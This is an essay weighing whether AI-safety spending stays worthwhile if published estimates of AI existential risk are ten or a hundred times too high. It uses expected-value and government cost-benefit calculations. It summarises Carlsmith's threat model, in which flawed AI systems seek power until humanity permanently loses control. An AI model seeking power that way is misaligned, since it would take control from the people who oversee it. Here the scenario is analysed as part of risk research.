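# Whether the case for reducing AI risk survives much lower probability estimates

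## The published estimates, the charge of inflation and the reply

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Part of the field works on existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. This would include an AI takeover that left people alive but never again in charge of their own future, but not a war that killed a third of all people if the survivors rebuilt. AI risk is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a stated period. Several well-known estimates put it at around 10%, and supporters of the field cite them as a reason for urgency. Critics say these figures are far too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. A common reply is that the work would be worthwhile even if the critics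 are right.

Nobody can obtain such a probability by counting past cases, because there are none. A figure of 10% is a degree of belief, or how confident a person is that the event will happen. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 10% chance should regard a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as worth about $10. Two careful people can reach different degrees of belief from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake, which is partly why the dispute over inflated figures has lasted so long.

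The reply also relies on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, more than a rescue certain to save five. A small probability can therefore matter a great deal when the stakes are large. In extreme cases, the same reasoning implies that a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh any certain good, a result that philosophers call fanaticism.

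### Estimates from before 2025

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI alone. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from natural pandemics at one in 10,000, so AI accounts for most of the total. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, notes that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford had already given a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100.

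Ord's 10% is a considered judgment rather than a calculation. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calculates a figure by breaking one route to catastrophe into six steps and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position (65%); people have strong incentives to build them (80%); systems with the right aims are much harder to make than flawed ones that are still attractive to use (40%); some flawed systems seek power in harmful ways (65%); their power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%); and the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the inputs subjective and unstable, and later raised the overall figure to more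 than 10%.

The largest set of estimates comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in October 2025 but reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions at random. The broadest concerned the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another concerned the probability that human inability to control advanced systems causes the same outcome, and a third limited the period to a hundred years. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. On another question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. A comparable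 survey in 2019 had a median of 2%.

A 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues also report, produced much lower figures. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. The first number is about a twenty-sixth of Ord's. Part of that gap arises because the question covered only extinction, not a permanent loss of control that people survive. The rest is disagreement that track records have not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall. Skill at short-term questions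 may also be a poor guide to skill at predicting an event in 2090.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

The newest expert panel was asked about a different event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates for two scenarios. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

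These numbers do not translate directly into AI risk. Most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors able to recover, so the extinction figure should be lower. But the question leaves out a loss of control without mass death. The same experts gave estimates for 2100 that differed fivefold depending on the pace of AI progress.

Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to under 0.01%, by the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, collects personal estimates reported in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with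 no stated period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

The period matters as much as the percentage. Hubinger's 10% may look like Ord's, but a constant 10% chance per decade would add up to about 65% over a century.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the broadest of the survey questions. These models learn from human writing, including much about AI risk, so their agreement with the human estimates is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

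### The charge of inflation

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued at greatest length that the estimates are inflated, in a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks". He criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that focuses heavily on existential risk. His disagreement with the movement is mostly empirical. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) expresses sympathy for maximising expected value, and even for fanaticism, but doubts that existential risk is high. The early parts of the series cover climate change, and the next three cover Carlsmith's report, including its premise that systems with very different goals would all find power useful.

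The method is to take a published number and examine the argument for it. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, does this for Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Ord cites fast progress in biotechnology, escapes of pathogens from laboratories, the Soviet weapons programme and a Japanese cult that tried to make anthrax. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but finds very little that connects them to the estimate. On natural pandemics, Thorstad adds that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would surely not produce even one existential catastrophe. A reader fairly objected that one should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19.

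An unsupported estimate is not necessarily too high, and if it is, the error need not be a factor of ten or a hundred. Thorstad holds that without a good argument the probability could lie almost anywhere, including at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested in a comment on Thorstad's update that people who know very little about a risk tend to name something between 1% and 90%, although thin evidence is equally compatible with values many orders of magnitude below 1%. For nuclear war, Grilo has estimated a yearly extinction risk of about six in a trillion, some 840,000 times lower than the existential risk that Grilo attributes to Ord. Others on the forum objected that so low a figure leaves too little room for the chance that the model behind it is wrong. Grilo's
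 estimate 
can at least draw on a long record of past conflicts, to which a curve can be fitted. AI has no such record, which makes both very low and high probabilities harder to derive.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* carried the criticism that the researcher surveys also inflate the danger, through the way they frame their questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She pointed out that the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part, but a weaker one to the possibility, which Grace also discusses, that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something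 far smaller. She does not consider the forecasts highly reliable, and offers them as rough estimates that call for closer study.

### The reply

The reply is that AI safety work would remain worthwhile even if the critics were right and the published estimate were divided by ten or a hundred. Much of its appeal is that one can accept it without taking a view on the true probability. How strong a claim this is depends on which published estimate is divided.

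| Estimate | Event and period | As published | Divided by 10 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, next hundred years | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, revised figure | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, by 2070 | over 10% | over 1% | over 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, lower of the medians | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
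| Superforecasters, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.038% | 0.0038% |

Dividing Ord's figure by 100 gives one in 1,000. Dividing the superforecasters' median by 100 gives about one in 26,000, but starting from that median already makes most of the reduction that the critics ask for.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made an early and influential version of the argument. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, maintained that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within a lifetime is enough to make the problem a priority, as is a 0.1% chance from biological threats. The argument doesn't depend on any premise about the distant future, and Nanda is sceptical of moral views that give future people great weight. Nanda compares the case to bridges and aircraft, for which a failure rate of one in a thousand would be scandalous.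 Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%, which could be cut ten to twenty times and still meet the 1% threshold. A hundredfold cut would bring it to 0.1–0.2%, below Nanda's threshold for AI but not the one for biological threats. One commenter thought the argument incomplete at any of these levels, because a large problem calls for action only if somebody has a plan to reduce it.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell holds that precaution and research are urgent if there is "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology, so the risk of catastrophe could be lower. If catastrophe followed in one case out of ten, it would be 0.1%. A critic in the comments put the chance of developing the technology well below 1% per decade, and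 argued that even at 1% the work would be a poor choice because nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist.

A third defender, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reaches a similar verdict from a very different premise. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) starts from the possibility that the future will hold 10⁵² people. With stakes that large, making risk reduction a hundred times less valuable does not change the verdict, and neither would far larger discounts. The argument is meant to hold even if the risk turns out to be one in a billion, whereas Nanda's would fail.

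Thorstad regards appeals of this sort as a way to avoid justifying a probability. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad argues that strong claims about the long-term future compete with countless others, so each starts with a very low probability, and a figure as high as 1% has to be justified. Chappell replied beneath the post that people reasonably differ about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that a critic cannot treat one set of starting assumptions as the default.

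The two sides are closer on a 1% risk than this exchange suggests. In a reply to Grilo dated 18 May 2023 and signed with Thorstad's name, Thorstad called even a 1% chance of literal extinction this century "life-alteringly frightening on many moral views (including mine!)". Thorstad added that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk should include an argument that the risk is a fair bit lower than 1%. So the best-known critic of the estimates grants that a risk one-tenth of Ord's figure would still be deeply alarming. Thorstad does not say there that any particular project would reduce the risk, or that reducing it would be a better use of money than the alternatives.

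Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on three further questions. What alternatives is AI safety work supposed to be worth more than, and how much of the risk would it remove? Is an expected value calculation reliable when the probability in it is very small? And how much is averting an AI catastrophe worth, given the background risk that some other existential catastrophe, now or in a later century, will destroy the same future anyway?

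## What "worthwhile" means: from the level of risk to the difference an action makes

Knowing that AI risk is 10% would not tell a donor what to do. The donor would also need to know how far a particular grant, law or research project would lower it. A short formula keeps the two quantities apart:

net expected benefit = (a × f × V) − cost − expected harm if the action backfires

Here a is AI risk before the action, and f is the relative reduction, the fraction of that risk that the action removes. V is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose a is 10% and a research programme removes one hundredth of it. The risk falls from 10% to 9.9%, an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the programme saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. There is a one in 1,000 chance that it prevents the catastrophe, and otherwise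 it saves nobody.

We cannot infer anything about f from a large a. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to destroy the Earth next week and too big to deflect, a would be 100%, f would be zero and a deflection programme would be worth nothing.

Relative and absolute reductions are easy to confuse. Cutting the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), from 99% to 90% raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by ten. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which increases the expected value by only a tenth. Both cuts are nine percentage points and would save the same expected number of lives. In the discussion beneath the forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, one participant mistakenly wrote that both would multiply the expected value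 of the future by ten.

The last term of the formula is there because safety work can do harm. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, notes that the rationalist community, an online movement that took up AI safety early, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its warnings about powerful AI may also have attracted people who cared more about the power than the danger. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of having increased it, and feared that a government spending $100 billion a year on the problem could leave the world worse off than spending nothing would. Some approaches also contradict each other. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the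 AI bubble*, one participant pointed out that it could hardly have been right to donate both to a charity that became a commercial AI developer and to lobbyists for a pause, though both donations might have been mistakes.

When a project might backfire, the effect of a lower a depends on the kind of harm it could do. If a project has a 60% chance of removing 2% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1% to it, on average it removes 0.8% of the risk, whether a is 10% or 0.01%. A lower a therefore shrinks the benefit without turning it into a loss. But if a rule to reduce the risk also delays a useful medicine, patients lose the same amount whatever a is, while the benefit shrinks as a falls. Such a rule could do net good when a is 10% and net harm when a is 0.1%, even if it cost nothing to run.

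### Three claims in one word

People who call AI safety work worthwhile may mean that its benefits exceed its costs. They may mean that society should spend more on it than it does now, which requires the benefits of additional spending to exceed its cost, whatever earlier spending achieved. Or they may mean that it is the best use of the next dollar or the next career, which requires it to do more good than malaria nets, pandemic preparedness and every other option.

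Sempere thinks that confusing questions of this kind has led people to overvalue projects aimed at the long-term future. Good headphones, for example, were worth at least $6,000 to Sempere in productivity and mental health, and Sempere would have paid that much if there had been no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish. Similarly, a donor who correctly values a cut in existential risk at billions of dollars should still refuse to pay billions if somebody else offers the same cut for millions.

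The prices proposed for cutting risk by 0.01 percentage points vary widely, partly because people were answering different questions. Among the answers Sempere collects, one person gave $100 million to $1 billion, based on a feel for the grants available. Another gave $3.5 billion, based on the value of saving people alive today. Sempere's own earlier answer was more than $70 billion.

### An invented $10 billion programme

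A hypothetical programme costs $10 billion and is assumed to remove 1% of AI risk, with no chance of backfiring. For simplicity, the catastrophe is extinction, and only the 8.2 billion people now alive count.

| AI risk (a) | Absolute reduction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 points | 8.2 million | about $1,200 |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 820,000 | about $12,000 |
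| 0.1% | 0.001 points | 82,000 | about $120,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 points | 8,200 | about $1.2 million |

Two benchmarks help interpret the last column. In figures updated in November 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) estimates that its four top charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). Governments use a much higher number, the value of a statistical life, to decide how much to spend on preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, and $10 million is a common round figure. The government figure is roughly 2,000 times higher because it measures what a life is worth to people who can afford to protect it, while GiveWell estimates how little a donor can spend to save one.

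By the government yardstick, the programme's benefits exceed its costs at every level of risk in the table, and would do so until AI risk fell to about 0.0012%, or one in 82,000. The case for spending more is weaker, because the easiest work usually comes first. If a second $10 billion removed only a tenth as much risk as the first, its benefits would exceed its costs only if AI risk were above about 0.012%, or one in 8,200.

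The programme does far worse when compared with the charities. The first $10 billion saves lives more cheaply than all four only if AI risk is above about 3.5%, and less cheaply than all four if the risk is below about 2.2%. For the less productive second $10 billion, those thresholds would be 35% and 22%. At a tenth of Ord's 10% estimate, the programme would still be worth its cost, but it would no longer save lives more cheaply than malaria nets. At a hundredth, it would cost more than 20 times as much per life saved as the most expensive of the four charities.

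The estimates also differ in quality. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence as exceptionally strong for three of the four programmes and very strong for the fourth. Each rating is based on many high-quality studies, except the one for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, which is based on a single high-quality study. A donor who dislikes relying on guesswork has a further reason to prefer these programmes.

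### What real work might achieve

The more effective the programme, the lower all of these break-even points would be. Estimates of f are even less reliable than estimates of a. Sempere explains that randomised trials, the best method in global health, are impossible here because we can't test different policies on separate copies of the world.

Sempere instead makes a rough estimate for technical AI safety research as a whole. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, have together cut existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 points, with a median of about $27 million. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the median is about $33 per expected life saved and the upper end is about $1,500. The median is far below what any malaria charity spends to save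 a life.

If AI risk were a hundred times lower than Sempere supposed, and researchers still removed the same fraction of it, $33 would become $3,300. That is about the same as the figure for GiveWell's cheapest charity, so on this estimate even the claim about the best use of money might just survive. But the 2-point upper limit is the largest figure Sempere found believable, and the calculation leaves out any harm the field has done. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the true reduction could be larger.

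*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives a much less optimistic estimate of how much risk spending can remove. Its economic model splits f into the share of the risk that spending could ever remove and the speed at which spending removes it. In the baseline case, half the risk is removable, and spending a full year of national income would eliminate half of the removable risk. Removing the first 1% of the total risk would then take about 3% of a year's income, or more than $800 billion for the United States alone. The invented programme achieves the same reduction for $10 billion, and Sempere's median implies about $270 million if AI risk is 10%.

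Those two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of about 3,000, while the critics' figures for a differ from the published estimates by a factor of only 10 or 100. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of the baseline 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% but spending is one-fifth as effective.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about f almost as widely. In the comments on Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, one person supposed that cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion, or $12,500 per expected life saved among people alive today. Counting seven generations instead of one lowered the figure to about $1,800, but the commenter doubted that this was enough to justify changing careers, given the uncertainty. Another commenter put the cost of the same reduction at under $10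 billion. A third expected the next $10 billion to reduce the risk by a full percentage point, and the $90 billion after that to achieve far less per dollar.

That last remark matters for anyone deciding whether to give more, as GiveWell illustrates with an example about malaria nets. The first $1 million is spent where malaria is most common and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been spent pays $8,000 for each life saved.

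Many new donors are entering AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (July 2026) also reports that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is more than doubling its donations this year, and that another, Macroscopic, is more than tripling its own. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. If good projects are scarcer than money, an extra dollar reduces risk less than past dollars did, while a person who can start or run a project may be more valuable than before. The best cause to donate to can therefore differ from the best cause to work on.

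### The $1 trillion argument

One argument on the forum puts a very large value on reducing a very small risk. World output is about $100 trillion a year and will probably grow at least tenfold over the next century, so humanity's survival must be worth at least $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars). Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1 trillion. So even somebody who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is only one in 1,000 should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it.

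The $1 quadrillion value placed on survival is modest. It comes to about $122,000 for each of 8.2 billion people, a small fraction of the value per life that the US government would use. But spending $1 trillion is justified only if it removes the whole risk (f = 1), and no available programme would do that. On the same valuation, and at a risk of one in 1,000, the invented programme would be worth $10 billion, exactly what it costs. A $1 trillion effort that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $100 billion, which is $900 billion less than its cost.

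The calculation is still useful as an upper limit. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, a forum question about what donors should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, applies the same reasoning to asteroids. Ord estimates the risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, so even a perfect defence would lower existential risk by only a hundredth of that amount. If every realistic defence costs much more than a hundredth of what donors would pay for 0.01 points, they should put their money elsewhere.

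Sempere's limit on that price produces a much lower ceiling for AI. It is based on the greatest effort humanity could plausibly make, in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of a certain catastrophe to zero. That effort would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. Sempere treats a higher cost as a warning that a project is grossly inefficient or a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a promised reward is so large that it outweighs the promise's near-zero credibility. By that standard, even eliminating a one in 1,000 risk would justify spending only about $30 billion, roughly 3% of the forum's figure. The invented programme would pass if the risk were 10%, because it would cost $1 billion per 0.01 points, but at 1% it would cost about three times the central limit.

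### Whether a smaller risk is easier to remove

The table keeps f at 1% while a falls, which is convenient but may be wrong. People usually lower an estimate of AI risk for a reason, and that reason is often relevant to f as well.

If the risk is low because ordinary engineering makes AI systems safe in nearly every case, and the remaining danger comes from a few known faults, a modest programme might remove a large part of that danger. If the risk (a) fell from 10% to 1% while the fraction of it that the programme removes (f) rose from 1% to 10%, the programme would still reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points at a cost of $1,200 per life, even though the critics were right that the risk is low.

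The risk might instead be low because catastrophe would require a failure that nobody has imagined. Researchers would then have little idea where to look, so f could fall along with a. If both fell tenfold, the cost per life would rise a hundredfold, to about $120,000. A similar problem arises if dangerous systems are many decades away and today's researchers cannot yet study anything like them.

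A third possibility is that other people will deal with the problem anyway. AI companies have commercial reasons to build systems that do what customers want, and governments may act once they see serious accidents. A donor's money would then mostly pay for work that somebody else was about to do. GiveWell has to allow for this even with malaria. When a donor funds one of its recommended programmes, GiveWell may move its own money to the next programme on its list, so the donor has in effect paid for that one. An extra donation to AI safety could therefore remove hardly any risk even if total spending removed a good deal.

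No general rule connects a with f, so a tenfold cut in the risk estimate can leave the cost per life unchanged or raise it much more than tenfold. The only firm limit is that an action can't remove more risk than exists. If AI risk is 0.1%, for example, no action can lower it by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### When 1% and 10% call for different choices

Some people doubt that the exact estimate matters. In one forum exchange, a participant asked what anybody would do differently about an approaching asteroid if the chance of impact were 10% instead of 1 or 2%. If the actions were the same, the difference would be "rather meaningless". Another participant replied that by the same argument the difference between 1% and 0.1%, or between 10% and 90%, would be meaningless too, and that at the extremes the probability clearly affects how much effort people should make. The first participant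 was not persuaded, and knew of no publicly available strategy for the next ten years that depended on the probability.

*Precise P(doom)* defends a similar view, that any figure between 1% and 99% leaves priorities much the same. A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, and would rather have broadly credible estimates than billions of dollars for risk reduction. Such estimates set budgets, and they can determine whether an action is good or bad. For example, an AI company deciding whether to delay a product for safety tests has to weigh the chance of an accident against the danger that a less careful rival releases one first. The post's defender replied that 1% would be enough to make a sensible company very cautious, but agreed that orders of magnitude matter even if finer precision does not.

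That concession covers most of what the critics are arguing about. A change in the estimate matters only if it changes the decision. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether Carlsmith's move from about 5% to more than 10% changed any of his recommendations. A move from 5% to 10% would not change the recommendation for the invented programme, because the cost per life would fall from about $2,400 to $1,200, and both figures are below those of the top charities. A move from 10% to 1% would change it, because the cost would rise from well below the charities' to well above.

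A lower estimate of AI risk can also make another danger the higher priority. The participant who answered the asteroid question said that people should concentrate on different things if the risk is 10% from pandemics and 1% from AI than if the numbers are reversed. *Precise P(doom)* avoids this problem by assuming that no other existential risk reaches 1%, but Ord puts engineered pandemics at one in 30. Dividing only his AI figure by ten would therefore leave pandemics more than three times as likely as AI to cause an existential catastrophe. A $10 billion programme that removed 1% of the pandemic risk would save a life for about $3,700, against $12,000 for an equivalent AI programme. If critics are right that Ord inflated both figures by the same factor, AI remains the greater risk.

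Smaller catastrophes complicate the ranking further. In the thread on the AI bubble, a defender of current spending argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify it, and that comparing expected values already accounts for what else the money could have done. A critic replied that the result depends on how likely other disasters are and how much lasting damage they would do. The critic thought it reasonable to estimate the risk of civilisational collapse at 1 to 2% a year, and to treat a collapse as nearly half as bad as extinction. At 1% a year, the risk is almost 10% over a decade, which by that estimate is about as bad as a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who accepted those figures and a 1% AI risk would have good reason to consider nuclear disarmament before AI safety, if money could reduce the risk of war about as effectively.

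## Counting only people alive today: cost-benefit tests at lower levels of risk

Governments have a standard procedure for deciding whether a small cut in the risk of death is worth its cost. Three recent studies apply it, or something close to it, to AI risk, without relying on the value of a vast future population. All three conclude that society should spend far more on reducing that risk than it does. But their main results assume risks of about 1% or more, so testing the critics' point means repeating the calculations with the risk divided by ten and by a hundred.

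### How agencies price a small risk

The procedure relies on the value of a statistical life, which the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. The figure does not measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

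Economists estimate the $100 from behaviour and surveys. Some compare wages in dangerous and safe jobs. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of being killed, they too value a statistical life at $10 million. Other researchers look at what people pay for smoke alarms or car safety options, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. The results vary by agency and rise with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's figure rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (2025) gives $13.6 million for the US health department.

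All of this evidence concerns small risks. EPA rules typically lower a person's annual risk of death by no more than one in 1,000. Removing a 10% risk would be a change a hundred times larger, and at $10 million per statistical life it would be worth $1 million to each person, which very few could pay. Even removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000, which Jones notes is more than a year's output per American (about $85,000). The sum falls to $10,000 for a 0.1% risk and $1,000 for a 0.01% risk. In this one respect, lower estimates make the method more reliable, because people do make choices about risks and sums of that size.

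Multiplying one person's valuation by 330 million Americans treats the end of the country as 330 million separate accidents, a problem that remains at lower risks. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may accept more risk to themselves than they would want humanity to run, since the species can replace an individual but not itself. If so, the official figures are too low for valuing risks to humanity as a whole.

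Official use of the method is also less secure than it was. In January 2026, NPR reported that the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Borunda, 2026). The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, although hundreds of studies link fine particles to disease. The rule that introduced the change still counted the cost to industry in dollars. An agency that finds decades of pollution research too uncertain is unlikely to accept a guess about AI. Spending that passes the test is therefore justified by the usual standard, but a particular government may still not agree to it.

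### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They leave out the value of future generations because many voters do not share the view that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. A government that took the view seriously would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

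They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war and get a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

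Most of the money would go on biology. Federal plans against biological threats account for about $176 billion over the decade, and a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater for another $122 billion. Nuclear measures would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance would also cost up to $10 billion. The total is $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow for $400 billion. They calculate the benefit as follows:

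1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
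5. The government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, and that alone exceeds the cost. The 7% discount rate is the highest in the 2003 federal guidance. The White House budget office replaced that guidance in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

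If a year of life is valued less highly, the package barely passes the cost-benefit test or fails it. American health researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley think this limit is badly out of date. They calculate that at $100,000 a year, the package would be worth at least $412 billion, just above its cost. At $50,000, it would be worth half as much and would fail the test.

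They consider most of these inputs too cautious and think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

If all three risks are ten times lower than Shulman and Thornley believe, and the package still removes the same fraction of them, the central benefit-cost ratio on their figures falls from 20 to 2, so the benefits still exceed the costs. If the risks are a hundred times lower, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the package fails the test. The cautious version starts at 1.6, so halving the risks is enough to bring it below 1.

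This test may be too harsh for a dispute about AI. Someone can think the AI figure is a hundred times too high and still accept the figures for pandemics and nuclear war (though Thorstad questions the pandemic estimate too). If only the AI risk is divided by a hundred, the combined risk for the decade falls from 1.85% to about 0.8%, and the central ratio falls only to about 9. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if all they did was make another COVID-19 less likely. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and there is at least a rough historical record of how often such pandemics occur. The package as a whole can therefore pass whether or not its AI component is worth funding.

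### The AI budget on its own

The AI component costs at most $10 billion, about 3% of the total. On the cautious inputs, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade, so the spending would have to eliminate only about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. The table repeats the calculation for lower risks. The last column uses $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley do not make these calculations, but all the inputs are theirs.

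| AI risk over a century | AI risk over a decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove, cautious inputs | Share, central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% | 6% |

At Ord's level of risk, spending $10 billion on AI safety passes the cost-benefit test unless the work is almost useless. If the risk is a tenth as high, the work has to eliminate between 1/160 and 1/65 of it to pass, which is still a modest requirement. If the risk is a hundredth as high, the work has to eliminate between 1/16 and 1/7 of it, and $10 billion might not be enough to do that.

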